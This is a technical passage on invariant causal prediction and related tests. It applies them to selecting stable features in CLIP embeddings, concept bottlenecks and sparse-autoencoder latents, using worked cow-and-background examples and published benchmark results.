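To illustrate the procedure with an invented example, suppose someone labels cut-out pictures of animals as "cow" or "other" by their outlines, making some mistakes, and then pastes each picture onto grass or sand. Feature A is 1 if the outline looks like a cow's, and feature B is 1 if the background is grass. The background depends only on the label Y and the environment, so the causal graph is A → Y → B. Each environment has 1,000 images, and the environments differ in how many outlines look like cows and in how closely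 the background follows the label.

The table gives the share of cows for every value of every subset. The counts for A and B together, rounded to whole images, follow from the other counts because B is independent of A once the label is known.

| Subset | Value | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | all images | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 620/1,000 = 0.62 | rejected |
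| {A} | A = 1 | 400/500 = 0.80 | 560/700 = 0.80 | kept |
| | A = 0 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/300 = 0.20 | |
| {B} | B = 1 | 450/500 = 0.90 | 350/500 = 0.70 | rejected |
| | B = 0 | 50/500 = 0.10 | 270/500 = 0.54 | |
| {A, B} | A = 1, B = 1 | 360/370 = 0.97 | 316/371 = 0.85 | rejected |
| | A = 1, B = 0 | 40/130 = 0.31 | 244/329 = 0.74 | |
| | A = 0, B = 1 | 90/130 = 0.69 | 34/129 = 0.26 | |
| | A = 0, B = 0 | 10/370 = 0.03 | 26/171 = 0.15 | |

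With only two binary features, the analyst can compare the proportions in each row directly. In the rejected subsets, every row differs between the environments by more than five standard errors. The test rejects every subset except {A}, so ICP returns A. The empty set is rejected because cows are more common in the second environment. This rejection is essential because it shows that some feature is needed to explain the difference.

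ICP can also give each feature a p-value, which is the largest p-value among the subsets without that feature. For A, those subsets are the empty set and {B}, and the p-value is less than one in ten million. For B, it is 1, because {A} explains the data perfectly without B.

### When ICP returns nothing

Now suppose that the second environment also has 500 cow-shaped outlines, 400 of them labeled "cow", and 500 other outlines, 100 of them labeled "cow". Both environments then have 500 "cow" labels, so the empty set passes the test, as does {A}. These two subsets have no feature in common, so ICP returns the empty set, although A predicts the label as well as before.

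The answer is uninformative but not wrong. If the environments never change how often A occurs, invariance alone gives no reason to prefer {A} to the empty set. Kook and colleagues show that ICP can recover all the direct causes if the environment directly affects each of them, again barring exact cancellations. An analyst who wants a classifier can instead choose the most accurate kept subset, here {A}, but ICP's guarantee does not cover that choice.

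Correlated features are another common reason for an empty result. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as environments. Their test kept three subsets of variables. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality and various economic measures. The intersection was empty because either mortality rate could replace the other.

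They therefore also report *defining sets*, the smallest groups of features that share at least one member with every kept subset. The two mortality rates form such a group, so at least one of them should be a cause, though the data aren't enough to tell which. Two SAE latents that both respond to a cow's head could also form a defining set, even though the intersection would drop both. If the empty set passes, no defining set exists.

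Empty answers are common in practice. Kook and colleagues applied their version of ICP to roughly ten real datasets and often found that the tests rejected every subset or none, depending on the choice of environment. In the application they report in detail, which studies the survival of 9,105 critically ill patients, the method selected age and cancer from eight candidates.

Testing every subset also becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because p features have 2^p subsets. The 13 attributes in an education dataset that Peters and colleagues analysed have 8,192 subsets, while the 768 coordinates of a CLIP embedding have about 10^231. Limiting the subsets to at most three coordinates still leaves about 75 million. For a dataset of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first used an ordinary predictive model to pick ten candidate causes per gene, then tested subsets of at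 most three. They could check eight of the cause-effect pairs against experiments, and six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guesses.

If such screening keeps all the true causes with probability 1 − α, it weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. For larger feature sets, *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact tests with soft invariance scores.

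### Comparing residuals

ICP leaves the choice of test open. For linear regression, Peters and colleagues offer two tests. For each environment, the first fits a regression to all the others, uses it to predict that environment's outputs, and checks whether the errors are larger than noise can explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outputs, across environments. If their mean or variance differs, the test rejects the subset. For class labels, they suggest fitting a logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, and comparing the mean residuals.

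In the cow example, the test correctly rejects the background, {B}. When both environments are pooled, 80% of the images on grass and 32% of those on sand show cows. The predicted count is therefore 560 cows in each environment, but the actual counts are 500 and 620. The mean residuals therefore differ between environments, at −0.06 and +0.06.

But a comparison of means can miss changes that cancel. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and both classes and both colours are equally common. The pooled prediction is 0.85 for one colour and 0.15 for the other. In the first environment, it is 0.05 too high for one colour and 0.05 too low for the other, so the mean residual is zero. The errors cancel in the second environment too. A test of mean residuals would therefore keep colour, which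 it should reject. A test of residual variance could detect the instability, because the variance is about 0.16 in the first environment and 0.09 in the second.

### Testing coefficients

A Wald test looks for such changes in the coefficients of the model. In the version that Kook and colleagues describe, the analyst adds the environment and its products with the features to the regression. For two environments, coded e = 0 and e = 1, and a binary label, this gives

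log [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] = θ + βᵀx_S + γ₀e + γ₁ᵀ(e · x_S).

If the relation is the same in both environments, γ₀ and all the entries of γ₁ are zero. The test measures how far their estimates are from zero, relative to their uncertainty.

In the cow example, the slope for the outline is 2.77 in both environments and the intercept does not change, so both γ terms are zero. The slope for the background falls from 4.39 to 0.69. On the coloured digits, the slope for colour rises from 2.77 to 4.39, so the Wald test detects the change that the mean residuals do not show.

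With the Wald test, a relation can appear to change between environments only because the model is wrong. Suppose the probability of "cow" rises steeply with a feature at first and then levels off. If one environment contains mostly low values and the other mostly high ones, a logistic regression with a linear term will have different slopes in the two environments, although the true relation is the same. In simulations by Kook and colleagues, the Wald test rejected invariant subsets too often even when the model was only slightly wrong.

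The main proposal is a more robust test. For each subset of features, it computes the residual of the label as before, then predicts the environment from the same features and computes a second residual. If the two residuals are correlated, the environment carries information about the label that the features do not, and the test rejects the subset. In the introductory example, X₁ causes Y, while Y and the environment both affect X₂. With 500 observations, only {X₁} left the two residuals uncorrelated, although X₁ and X₂ together predicted Y more accurately.

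This test is robust, but it can miss some changes because it averages the association between label and environment over all values of the features. On the coloured digits, the changes for the two colours are opposite and again cancel. It therefore makes sense to run the Wald test as well. If only the Wald test rejects, either the model is wrong or the change averages out, and a plot of the label against the feature in each environment can show which.

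### Conditional independence tests for nonlinear relations

The relation between an embedding coordinate and a label may have no convenient formula. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six approaches that test Y ⟂ E | X_S more directly:

| Approach | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Kernel test | Whether Y and E are still dependent after accounting for X_S, using flexible similarity functions |
| Residual prediction | Whether E and X_S can predict the residuals of a nonlinear regression |
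| Environment prediction | Whether adding Y to X_S makes it easier to predict E |
| Target prediction | Whether adding E to X_S makes it easier to predict Y |
| Residual distribution | Whether a nonlinear regression on pooled data leaves the same distribution of residuals in every environment |
| Quantile prediction | Whether Y exceeds its predicted quantiles equally often in every environment |

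Environment prediction and target prediction suit images well because the analyst can use any good classifier. For example, one classifier can predict the camera location from the selected features, and a second can predict it from the same features and the species. If the second is clearly more accurate on new images, the relation between the features and the species differs between locations.

Each approach can miss some changes between environments. Target prediction, in the regression version that Heinze-Deml and colleagues study, cannot detect a change that affects only the noise in Y. Comparing residual distributions can miss a change in slope. Suppose that Y = 2X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in the other, with equally many examples and the same distribution of X, symmetric around zero. The pooled slope is 0.5, which leaves residuals of 1.5X + N and −1.5X + N. These have the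 same distribution, so the test keeps X even though its effect has changed sign. The analyst can detect this change by also checking whether the residuals in each environment correlate with X.

When a conditioning feature is continuous, no test can control false rejections for every possible distribution and still detect real differences. The test has to assume a smooth relation, a parametric model or some other restriction. Binary features such as A and B avoid this problem because many images share exactly the same value.

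In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, all six approaches kept the rate of false causes close to or below 5%, but they found few true ones. The overlap between the selected and true sets of causes, where 1 means a perfect match, reached at most about a third for a variable with one cause and about a tenth for a variable with three. For one target, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 observations reduced the overlap, because small errors in the fitted models became statistically significant and the test rejected the true set.

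### When the label causes the feature

In the cow example, the outline determines the label. In photographs labelled by species, the species usually determines the outline, so a shift in class frequencies can make ICP reject a good feature.

Suppose that an outline detector responds to 80% of cows and 20% of other animals in both environments, and that the share of cows rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The probability that an image with A = 1 shows a cow then rises from 0.80 to

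0.80 · 0.62 / (0.80 · 0.62 + 0.20 · 0.38) ≈ 0.87.

For A = 0, it rises from 0.20 to 0.29. With 1,000 images per environment, each difference is about three standard errors, so the test rejects {A}. A change in the frequency of Y is an intervention on Y, which ICP's assumptions exclude.

The most direct remedy is to compare environments within each class, which tests whether A ⟂ E | Y. The detector passes this test, but the background fails because, in the table above, 90% of cows are on grass in the first environment and 56% in the second.

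Alternatively, the analyst can rebalance the labels by giving each cow image in the second environment a weight of 0.50/0.62 ≈ 0.81 and each image of another animal a weight of 0.50/0.38 ≈ 1.32. The classes are then equally common, and P(cow | A = 1) returns to 0.80. The unequal weights reduce precision, here about as much as losing 58 of the 1,000 images would. But rebalancing makes the empty set pass, so the intersection that ICP returns is empty. The analyst then has to judge features or subsets individually, without the guarantee that comes with the intersection.

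A third option is to use a logistic model. A change in class frequencies shifts its intercept but leaves the slope for A at 2.77. The analyst can therefore give each environment its own intercept and test only γ₁, the change in the slopes.

Applying any of these remedies safely requires considering the causal direction. In the original cow example, where the outline causes the label, 80% of cows have a cow-shaped outline in the first environment and 90% in the second. A test within each class would therefore reject the outline (A), even though it is the only true cause.

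If only a few environments have an unusual mix of labels, the analyst can also keep the original condition but allow for exceptions. Peters and colleagues consider the case where interventions affect Y in at most V environments, and the analyst does not know which. A subset then passes if it is invariant across some group that leaves out at most V environments. With five camera locations and V = 1, for example, the analyst would test all five together and each group of four. This prevents one odd location from ruling out a sound feature, but it also lets through a spurious feature whose relation to Y changes at only one location.

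### What a passed test means

A test that finds no difference may have too little data. With the same proportions as in the table but only 100 images per environment, the difference between 50% and 62% cows is 1.7 standard errors. The test would detect it only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, it would keep the empty set, and ICP would return nothing.

Low power does little harm in ICP because accepting extra subsets can only remove features from the answer. It is much more dangerous when the analyst tests features one at a time and selects all that pass, because a spurious feature can then pass just because its test is weak. Tests are weakest for rare features. In the Sparse CLIP model of Qin and colleagues, for example, an average coordinate is active on about 7 of 1,000 images. Even with 20 active images in each environment, a test would detect a drop in the share of cows from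 90% to 70% only about a third of the time. Selecting every feature that passes would therefore favour rare features, regardless of what they respond to.

Multiple testing also works differently in the two procedures. ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests, but Kook and colleagues point out that an analyst who tries several definitions of the environment should divide α by the number of definitions. The same correction applies when the analyst looks for the causes of several outputs, or tries a linear test first and then a nonlinear one.

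If someone instead tests 768 coordinates one at a time at the 5% level, about 38 will fail by chance even if all are stable. Dividing α by 768 prevents most of these false rejections, but it also makes spurious features harder to reject, so a method that selects the features that pass will keep more spurious ones.

An equivalence test requires evidence that a feature is stable, rather than assuming stability until the data show a difference. The analyst first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and calls the feature stable only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

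In the cow example, the intervals for the outline are ±3.9 points for A = 1 and ±4.8 points for A = 0, so A just passes. With 100 images per environment, the intervals would be about ±12 and ±15 points, and the result would be "undecided" rather than "stable". A margin also helps with very large datasets. If 50,000 images in each environment have A = 1, an ordinary test rejects A for a change from 80% to 81%, which hardly matters for classification.

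With equivalence tests, a false positive now means calling an unstable feature stable, so correcting for multiple tests makes that mistake less likely. The margin is difficult to choose. The analyst should base it on the loss of accuracy that is acceptable in the application, and should set it before looking at the results.

### A posterior instead of a verdict

Two Bayesian methods from 2025 replace the decision to reject or keep with degrees of belief. In Bayesian Invariance Modeling, Wu and colleagues treat the invariant set S as an unknown quantity and compute the probability of each candidate from the data:

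p(S | data) ∝ p(S) · Π_e Π_i g(y_ei | x_S,ei) / p_e(y_ei | x_S,ei).

Here p(S) is the prior probability, i indexes the examples in environment e, p_e is a model fitted to that environment alone, and g is a model fitted to all environments together. If the relation is the same in every environment, the pooled model fits as well as the separate ones and the ratio is close to 1. If the relation differs between environments, the pooled model fits worse and the product shrinks as examples are added.

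In the cow example, the product is 1 for {A}, about 4 · 10⁻⁷ for the empty set and far smaller for the subsets that contain B. With equal prior probabilities, {A} therefore has almost all the posterior probability. In the balanced version, the empty set and {A} both have a product of 1, so each has a posterior probability of one half. ICP returns nothing in this case, but the posterior still gives the outline a 50% chance of belonging to the invariant set and the background almost none.

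Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true set as data accumulate, and faster when the environments differ more. The result assumes that exactly one invariant set exists. Exact computation still requires going through all 2^p subsets, so they developed an approximation that estimates one probability per feature. They ran it on 6,169 genes without screening and report higher accuracy than earlier methods.

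The posterior only compares candidates with each other, so one can get a high probability even when none of them is invariant. With the outline detector and the changing share of cows, the product for {A} is only about 8 · 10⁻⁵, because the relation differs between environments. The products for the other subsets are even smaller, so {A} gets a posterior probability of over 99%. {A} is the right feature here, but a spurious feature could get a high posterior probability in the same way. ICP would reject all the subsets, which would show that an assumption has failed. Someone using the Bayesian method should therefore check the products as well as the posterior.

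Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction, by Madaleno and colleagues, fits one regression with all the features instead of searching over subsets. Feature d has its own coefficient β_d^e in each environment e. These coefficients come from a common normal distribution with mean μ_d and spread τ_d, which the model estimates. A feature counts as invariant if it passes two checks.

One check tests whether the effect differs from zero by comparing the coefficient's 95% highest-density interval, which contains its most credible values, with a small region around zero. An interval entirely outside the region indicates an effect, one entirely inside indicates a negligible effect, and a partial overlap is inconclusive. This resembles an equivalence test, but it cannot declare an effect negligible when the posterior is bell-shaped, because Madaleno and colleagues set the region's half-width to a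 tenth of the posterior standard deviation. The 95% interval is then about 20 times as wide as the region and cannot fit inside it.

The other check measures how much the coefficients vary between environments. With δ_d^e = β_d^e − μ_d, the pooling factor is

γ_d = 1 − Var_e(E[δ_d^e]) / E[Var_e(δ_d^e)],

where E[·] denotes the posterior mean and Var_e the variance across environments. As data accumulate, γ_d approaches 1 if the coefficient is the same in all environments and 0 otherwise.

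In the cow example, a logistic regression on both features gives the outline a coefficient of 2.77 in each environment, while the background's coefficient falls from 4.39 to 0.69. Fitting this one model in each environment is therefore enough to identify the outline as the stable feature. This works because the background is independent of the outline given the label. It fails in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where adding an effect of Y as a predictor cuts the cause's coefficient from 1 in both environments to 0.09 in one and 0.05 in the other. A method that always includes every feature can therefore miss a cause whose coefficient is stable when it is the only predictor. ICP would also miss this cause, because the noise in Y changes between the environments and every subset of features therefore fails with enough data.

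### Testing against the model's own prediction

All these tests can also use the model's prediction in place of the true label, but this changes what the results mean. The full set of coordinates then always passes, because a frozen model computes its prediction from them by a fixed rule.

Suppose a frozen classifier answers "cow" whenever the background is grass. On the images in the cow example, {B} passes the invariance test because B determines the prediction. If grass were more common in one environment than in the other, the empty set would fail and ICP would return B. That answer is correct, since the background causes the prediction, but anyone who read it as a list of robust features would select the wrong feature.

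Testing only part of the representation can still be informative. Among images with a cow-shaped outline, this classifier outputs "cow" for 74% in the first environment and 53% in the second. The set {A} therefore fails the test, which shows that the classifier uses something besides the outline that varies between environments. A pass would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might use only the outline, or it might also use another cue that accompanies the outline equally often in both environments.

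## Selecting concepts and sparse features in vision-language models

ICP's search over subsets is already impractical for the 768 coordinates of a CLIP embedding, and it is even less practical for sparse features. A sparse autoencoder with eight latents per coordinate has 6,144 latents, which form about 10^1849 subsets. Testing only the 39 billion subsets of at most three latents would take more than a year at a thousand tests per second. Methods for concepts and sparse features therefore replace the search with a faster procedure, and most of them also drop the invariance test.

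### Substitutes for testing every subset

The simplest substitute is to screen features one at a time, which takes only 6,144 tests. But screening can reject a sound feature that predicts the label consistently only in combination with another. Suppose the label "grazing cow" applies whenever a photograph shows a cow with its head lowered. If cows lower their heads in 50% of the photographs at one location and 80% at another, the probability of the label given a cow's outline rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The outline therefore fails the test on its own, although it would pass together with posture.

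A regularised search fits one model to all the features at once. It minimises the prediction error plus two penalties, one for using many features and one for performing differently across environments. This needs a single optimisation instead of a test for each of the 2^d subsets of d features, but the objective can have many local minima, so the features it selects may depend on the starting point.

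Soft scoring rates each feature by how stable its relation to the label appears, instead of either keeping or rejecting it outright. Features with higher scores are more likely to be selected, so an error in one score does limited harm.

An analyst who already knows which cues are spurious can skip the search and just find and remove the features that represent those cues. This is convenient in vision-language models because the analyst can specify a cue in words, such as "water background". The result depends on whether the analyst named the right cues.

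### Turning ICP into soft guidance

Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection (CGDFS), by Malarkkan and colleagues, combines soft scores with a regularised search. It represents a selection as a mask s, which multiplies each of the p features by a number between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 500 masks from random choices and from standard selection methods, such as sparse linear models and tree-based rankings. Features with higher ICP invariance scores enter these masks more often.
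2. Train a diffusion model on the masks. It learns to remove noise that the training procedure has added, and so learns which combinations of features are typical.
3. Fit a small predictor in each environment and define the score of a mask as U(s) = mean loss + λ · variance of the loss across environments. Lower is better.
4. Start from ten random masks and update each one 100 times. Every update moves the mask towards typical combinations and towards a lower U, with some random noise.
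5. Take the k largest entries of each final mask, then select the k features that appear most often among the ten.

ICP influences only the first step. A feature with a poor invariance score can still be selected if it predicts well, so violating an ICP assumption does not rule out good features. However, the method loses ICP's guaranteed limit on the chance of selecting false causes.

The score U does not measure invariance in the sense of Y ⟂ E | X_S. Each environment has its own predictor, so the variance term measures whether the features predict the label equally well across environments, not whether they relate to it in the same way. If a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and disagrees 90% of the time in the other, both predictors are equally accurate and the variance is zero.

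In the cow example from the discussion of ICP, with ideal predictors, logarithmic loss and the default λ of 0.1, U is 0.500 for the outline, 0.490 for the background and 0.373 for both together, so the background ranks above the outline. The outline would rank above the background only if λ exceeded about 0.48, and above the pair only if λ exceeded about 9. The ICP scores would favour the outline, but only because of the pool of masks.

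Malarkkan and colleagues tested CGDFS on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 561 features, including credit records, house prices and activity measurements. They created the environments by splitting the data on chosen attributes or transforming groups of features. They compared CGDFS with seven baselines, including ICP, random-forest rankings and direct optimisation of U, by giving the features each method selected to a simple linear model. CGDFS had the best average result on all 12 datasets. On credit-card data, its F1 score, which balances false positives against false negatives, was 0.762, compared with 0.748 for ICP.

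In an ablation study, removing the ICP guidance made results vary more across environments on all four datasets, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On one regression dataset, removing it lowered the error from 22.9 to 20.3. Some of the reported figures also disagree. For example, the full method's F1 score on the credit-card data is 0.762 in the main comparison and 0.725 in the ablation. None of the experiments used images or a vision-language model, and Malarkkan and colleagues describe scaling to very large numbers of features as an open problem. The results are therefore not evidence that the method would work on CLIP coordinates or SAE latents.

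### Erasing concepts that describe a style

For concept scores, the text encoder can stand in for missing environments. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, start from a linear concept bottleneck model. A model trained on photographs may learn that apples are red and waxy, which is no help with a pencil sketch. Their method, LanCE, asks a language model for 200 descriptions of visual styles and uses CLIP's text encoder to estimate how each style would change the concept scores:

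Δa(p, y) = C · [t("a p of a y") − t("a photo of a y")].

Here p is a style such as "sketch", y is a class such as "apple", t is the text encoder and the rows of C are the concept vectors. Training minimises the classification error plus the average size of W · Δa(p, y), where W contains the weights from concepts to classes. The penalty is zero if the class scores stay the same when a photograph becomes a sketch.

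The penalty may not remove any concepts. Suppose a sketch lowers the score for "red colour" by 0.10 and the score for "waxy surface" by 0.05. If their weights are 5 and −10, their effects cancel exactly, although the model still uses both concepts. A reader who treats the remaining concepts as robust features could therefore be misled.

Zeng and colleagues added the penalty to three kinds of concept bottleneck. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the one whose concepts come from a language model:

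| Benchmark | Photographs, without → with penalty | New style, without → with penalty | New style, zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, photographs to paintings | 81.9 → 82.3 | 56.2 → 59.6 | 52.8 |
| Animals, photographs to clip art | 97.1 → 97.3 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 90.3 |
| Animals, photographs to sculptures | 97.4 → 98.1 | 74.6 → 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Vehicles, photographs to 3D models | 99.9 → 99.9 | 63.2 → 68.0 | 66.3 |

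The penalty improved accuracy on every new style without lowering it on photographs. With the penalty, the concept model also beat an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP embeddings in three of the four new styles. In two of them, however, it was still less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, which uses no training on the task.

Much of the benefit depends on naming the right style. When Zeng and colleagues left out the descriptions relevant to the test images, the gain fell from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points on paintings and from 5.4 to 3.1 on sculptures. They also asked the language model for concepts that all styles share, which would make the penalty unnecessary. This worked for some training styles but not others, and small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects.

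LanCE assumes invariance and does not test it, because all the training images come from one domain. Zeng and colleagues checked whether text can describe a change of style. For each class, they subtracted the average embedding of one style from that of another and had a captioning system describe the difference, which produced words such as "sketch", "sculpture" and "white". This supports using text to simulate styles, but it does not show whether the relation between concepts and labels stays the same across styles. For example, red objects may be rarer in sketches, but red may still be as good a sign of an apple when it does appear.

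### Three failures of concept bottlenecks

An earlier method adapts the bottleneck after deployment instead of making it robust in advance. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three failures and pair each with a remedy:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores change although the concepts are still present | Blur lowers the score for "beak" | Adjust the concept vectors until each class has scores like those in training |
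| The classifier relies on concepts that now accompany other classes | Waterbirds appear on land | Refit the weights on the concepts |
| The concept list lacks something that the new data require | No concept describes a new setting | Learn additional concept vectors |

The new data have no labels, so Choi and colleagues used the more confident of two predictions, one from zero-shot CLIP and one from a linear classifier trained on the original data. On Waterbirds, the average accuracy of one bottleneck fell from 97.8% on the original data to 32.0% after the shift, and adaptation raised it to 60.7%. On MetaShift, the same bottleneck's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 84.5%, and adaptation raised it to 93.7%.

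Zero-shot CLIP scored 61.1% and 94.7% on the shifted data. All three kinds of bottleneck that Choi and colleagues adapted scored within two percentage points of these figures after adaptation, so they may largely have learned to copy zero-shot CLIP. Adaptation also lowered accuracy where the original bottleneck was already more accurate than its substitute labels. For one bottleneck that learned its concepts from data, accuracy on noisy and blurred images fell from 89.8% to 85.1%.

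This method refits the relation between concepts and labels for each new domain rather than selecting invariant features, so a background concept can keep a large weight as long as it suits the current images. The three failures are still useful for diagnosis. For example, if blur changes the score for "beak", the problem is how the concept is scored, and removing the concept would not fix that.

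### Leakage and the effect of pruning a concept

An analyst can also remove a spurious concept by hand. Because information leaks between concepts, the effect of removing one depends on how the model combines them. Bénard and colleagues replace the usual linear layer with gradient-boosted trees, a combination of many small decision trees, and break the result down into one curve per concept, showing how that concept's score raises or lowers the score of a class. The method drops concepts whose curves contribute little to the variation in the class score, then refits the trees.

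The researchers measured leakage by adding a degraded copy of every concept, with the highest 20% of its scores cut off and random noise added. The copies contain nothing useful that the originals lack. With about five concepts per class on Waterbirds, 78% of the concepts that a sparse linear model selected were degraded copies, compared with none for the tree-based method. On ImageNet, the figures were 72% and 4%. The tree-based method was also more accurate on Waterbirds (67.7% compared with 57.5%), but slightly less accurate on a dataset of 200 bird species with few images of each.

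A small simulation shows how a linear model can give weight to an irrelevant concept. Only concept 1 affects the class score, which stays at zero while concept 1 is below 0.5 and then rises steeply. Concept 2 is high when concept 1 is low. A linear model with concept 1 alone explained 80% of the variance in the class score, and adding concept 2 raised this to 94%, because the two together can approximate the bend in the curve. The tree-based method fitted the bend using concept 1 and gave concept 2 almost no weight.

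Suppose an analyst prunes concept 2 from the linear model. Without noise, the class score equals 10 · g₁ + 5 · g₂ − 5, where g₁ and g₂ are the two concept scores. If the other weights stay fixed, deleting g₂ lowers some class scores by as much as 5, and the model predicts worse than one that always returns the average. If the analyst refits the model, it explains 80% of the variance again. A collapse after pruning may therefore reflect how a linear model divides its weights, even if the concept was irrelevant. Comparing the results before and after refitting distinguishes this effect from the loss of a relevant concept.

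Bénard and colleagues define a concept as relevant if it adds information about the label in the training distribution. They do not compare the concept's relation to the label across environments. The background in Waterbirds therefore counts as relevant, because it predicts the label very well in training. Their method reduces the number of stand-ins for a concept, which makes pruning more predictable, but the analyst still has to decide what to prune.

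### Finding and removing spurious SAE directions

For sparse features, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a method called DIAL. The user names the spurious attributes, for example "male" and "female" if a model confuses gender with hair colour. DIAL then finds the SAE latents that represent them. CLIP itself sorts the images into those with attribute a and those without, and every latent j receives the score

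S_j = (average activation with a − average activation without a) · cos(f_j, t_a),

where f_j is the latent's direction and t_a is the text embedding of the attribute. The method ranks latents by the size of this score and keeps the smallest group that accounts for a chosen share α of the total. After down-weighting and pruning outlying directions, it collects the remaining ones in a subspace with orthonormal basis Q and removes part of the embedding ê:

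ê_clean = ê − λ · QQᵀê.

If λ is 1, nothing remains of the embedding in that subspace, and if λ is 0.5, half remains.

DIAL changes only images flagged as suspicious. An image is flagged if its embedding is closer to the centre of another class than to that of its predicted class, or if most of its nearest neighbours have a different prediction. On Waterbirds, a variant of the method had a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% with this restriction and 51.6% without it. A group is a combination of class and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

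The variant, DIAL+, does not need the user to name anything. It sets each latent to zero in turn, records whether the predicted class changes, and treats as spurious the latents whose removal changes it most often among the suspicious images. But zeroing a latent for the bird's beak can change a prediction too, so this procedure may remove a feature the classifier ought to use.

Yalavarthi and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets, with a medical relative of CLIP for skin lesions and chest X-rays. The strongest baseline overall, TIE, shifts image embeddings along directions derived from text, but it requires extra data and a spurious-attribute label for every image. The table shows the accuracy of the worst group in per cent, using CLIP ViT-L/14 for the first three datasets:

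| Dataset | Zero-shot | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| COVID-19 (chest X-rays) | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 |

DIAL improved on zero-shot classification in every case, although the gains on satellite images and chest X-rays were small. With the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32, DIAL scored 52.8% on Waterbirds, below two other methods that need no labels. DIAL+ scored 42.3%, barely above the zero-shot result of 41.4%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "land background" and "water background" are too varied for a short description to capture.

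DIAL's worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the choice of SAE. Across three types of SAE, it ranged from 41.5% to 68.7% on Waterbirds. On the chest X-rays, it was 20.7% with one type, less than half the accuracy without any intervention.

DIAL selects latents by measuring how strongly each one represents the named attributes, which it assumes are spurious. It does not test the latents for invariance during selection. The evaluation by group does use true labels, and it shows whether the classifier as a whole works when the usual link between class and attribute breaks, but not whether any individual remaining latent is stable.

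### How much to discard

Projecting out a whole subspace can remove spurious information that remains after zeroing a list of latents, but it can also damage useful features. Suppose an embedding is the sum of two directions of length 1, one for water and one for a bird's webbed feet, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Setting the water latent to zero leaves the webbed-feet direction, which still points partly towards water. Projecting out the water direction removes that overlap, and with it 36% of the squared length of the webbed-feet direction. Projection worked better than zeroing in the experiments of Yalavarthi and colleagues, though they note that it can damage neighbouring features.

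The best amount to remove varied widely. DIAL used α = 0.65 and λ = 0.9 for Waterbirds with the larger CLIP model, but only α = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 for skin lesions. It selected these values without labels, by looking for embeddings equally similar to the two opposing attributes. This criterion measures how well the attribute was removed, but not what else was removed with it. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.6% while worst-group accuracy rose by 37 points, a trade-off most users would accept. A held-out set labelled for both class and attribute would show when the loss in average accuracy outweighs the gain for the worst group.

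An unstable feature can still be worth keeping if its relation to the label changes in strength but not in direction. In the cow example, among images with the same outline, grass makes "cow" more likely in both environments, though much less so in the second. A model fitted to the pooled data with the outline alone has a logarithmic loss of 0.50 in each environment. Adding the background lowers the loss to 0.31 in the first environment but raises it to 0.53 in the second, so the average loss falls considerably and the worst-case loss rises slightly. A strict invariance test would discard the background regardless of this trade-off.

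Partial invariance is a compromise that requires a stable relation only within a group of similar environments. Suppose new photographs come from farms like those in the first environment, where 90% of cows and 10% of other animals stand on grass. The background is then a stable cue, and a classifier that uses it is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one that uses only the outline. But on images like those in the second environment, the classifier that uses the background is right only 58% of the time, while the outline classifier is still right 80% of the time.

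Keeping the background therefore gains 10 points in familiar conditions and loses 22 in the others. If q is the share of images from the unfavourable environment, the classifier with the background is more accurate on average when

0.90 · (1 − q) + 0.58 · q > 0.80,

which means when q is below about 31%. This calculation needs an estimate of where the model will run, which the training data may not provide. It also treats all errors alike. If the errors fall mainly on one group, such as patients at a particular hospital, a user may prefer the outline even when q is small.

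## Projecting CLIP embeddings onto an invariant subspace

DIAL removes directions that match cues someone has named, whereas CLIP-ICM (Invariant Causal Mechanism of CLIP) uses paired edits to learn which directions to remove. Song and colleagues edit each training image or its caption in ways that should not affect the class, measure the directions in which the edits shift the embeddings, and classify with the remaining directions. Both CLIP encoders stay frozen.

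### What fine-tuning loses

The motivating experiment uses the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. A linear classifier on CLIP embeddings is about 23 percentage points less accurate at a location when that location is omitted from training. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole image encoder on some of the species at the training locations. At the omitted location, accuracy on these species rose from 33.9% to 63.6%. On species left out of the fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 24.6%, so the model had become worse at recognising an animal from its name alone.

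The explanation relies on the causal graph from the first section. Fine-tuning gives weight to both the invariant factors and the variant ones, which the environment alters. When a new location shifts the variant factors, images cross a decision boundary that was correct for the old locations. Using only the invariant factors would avoid this, but we can't tell from CLIP's coordinates which factors they represent.

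### Why a linear map might recover the invariant factors

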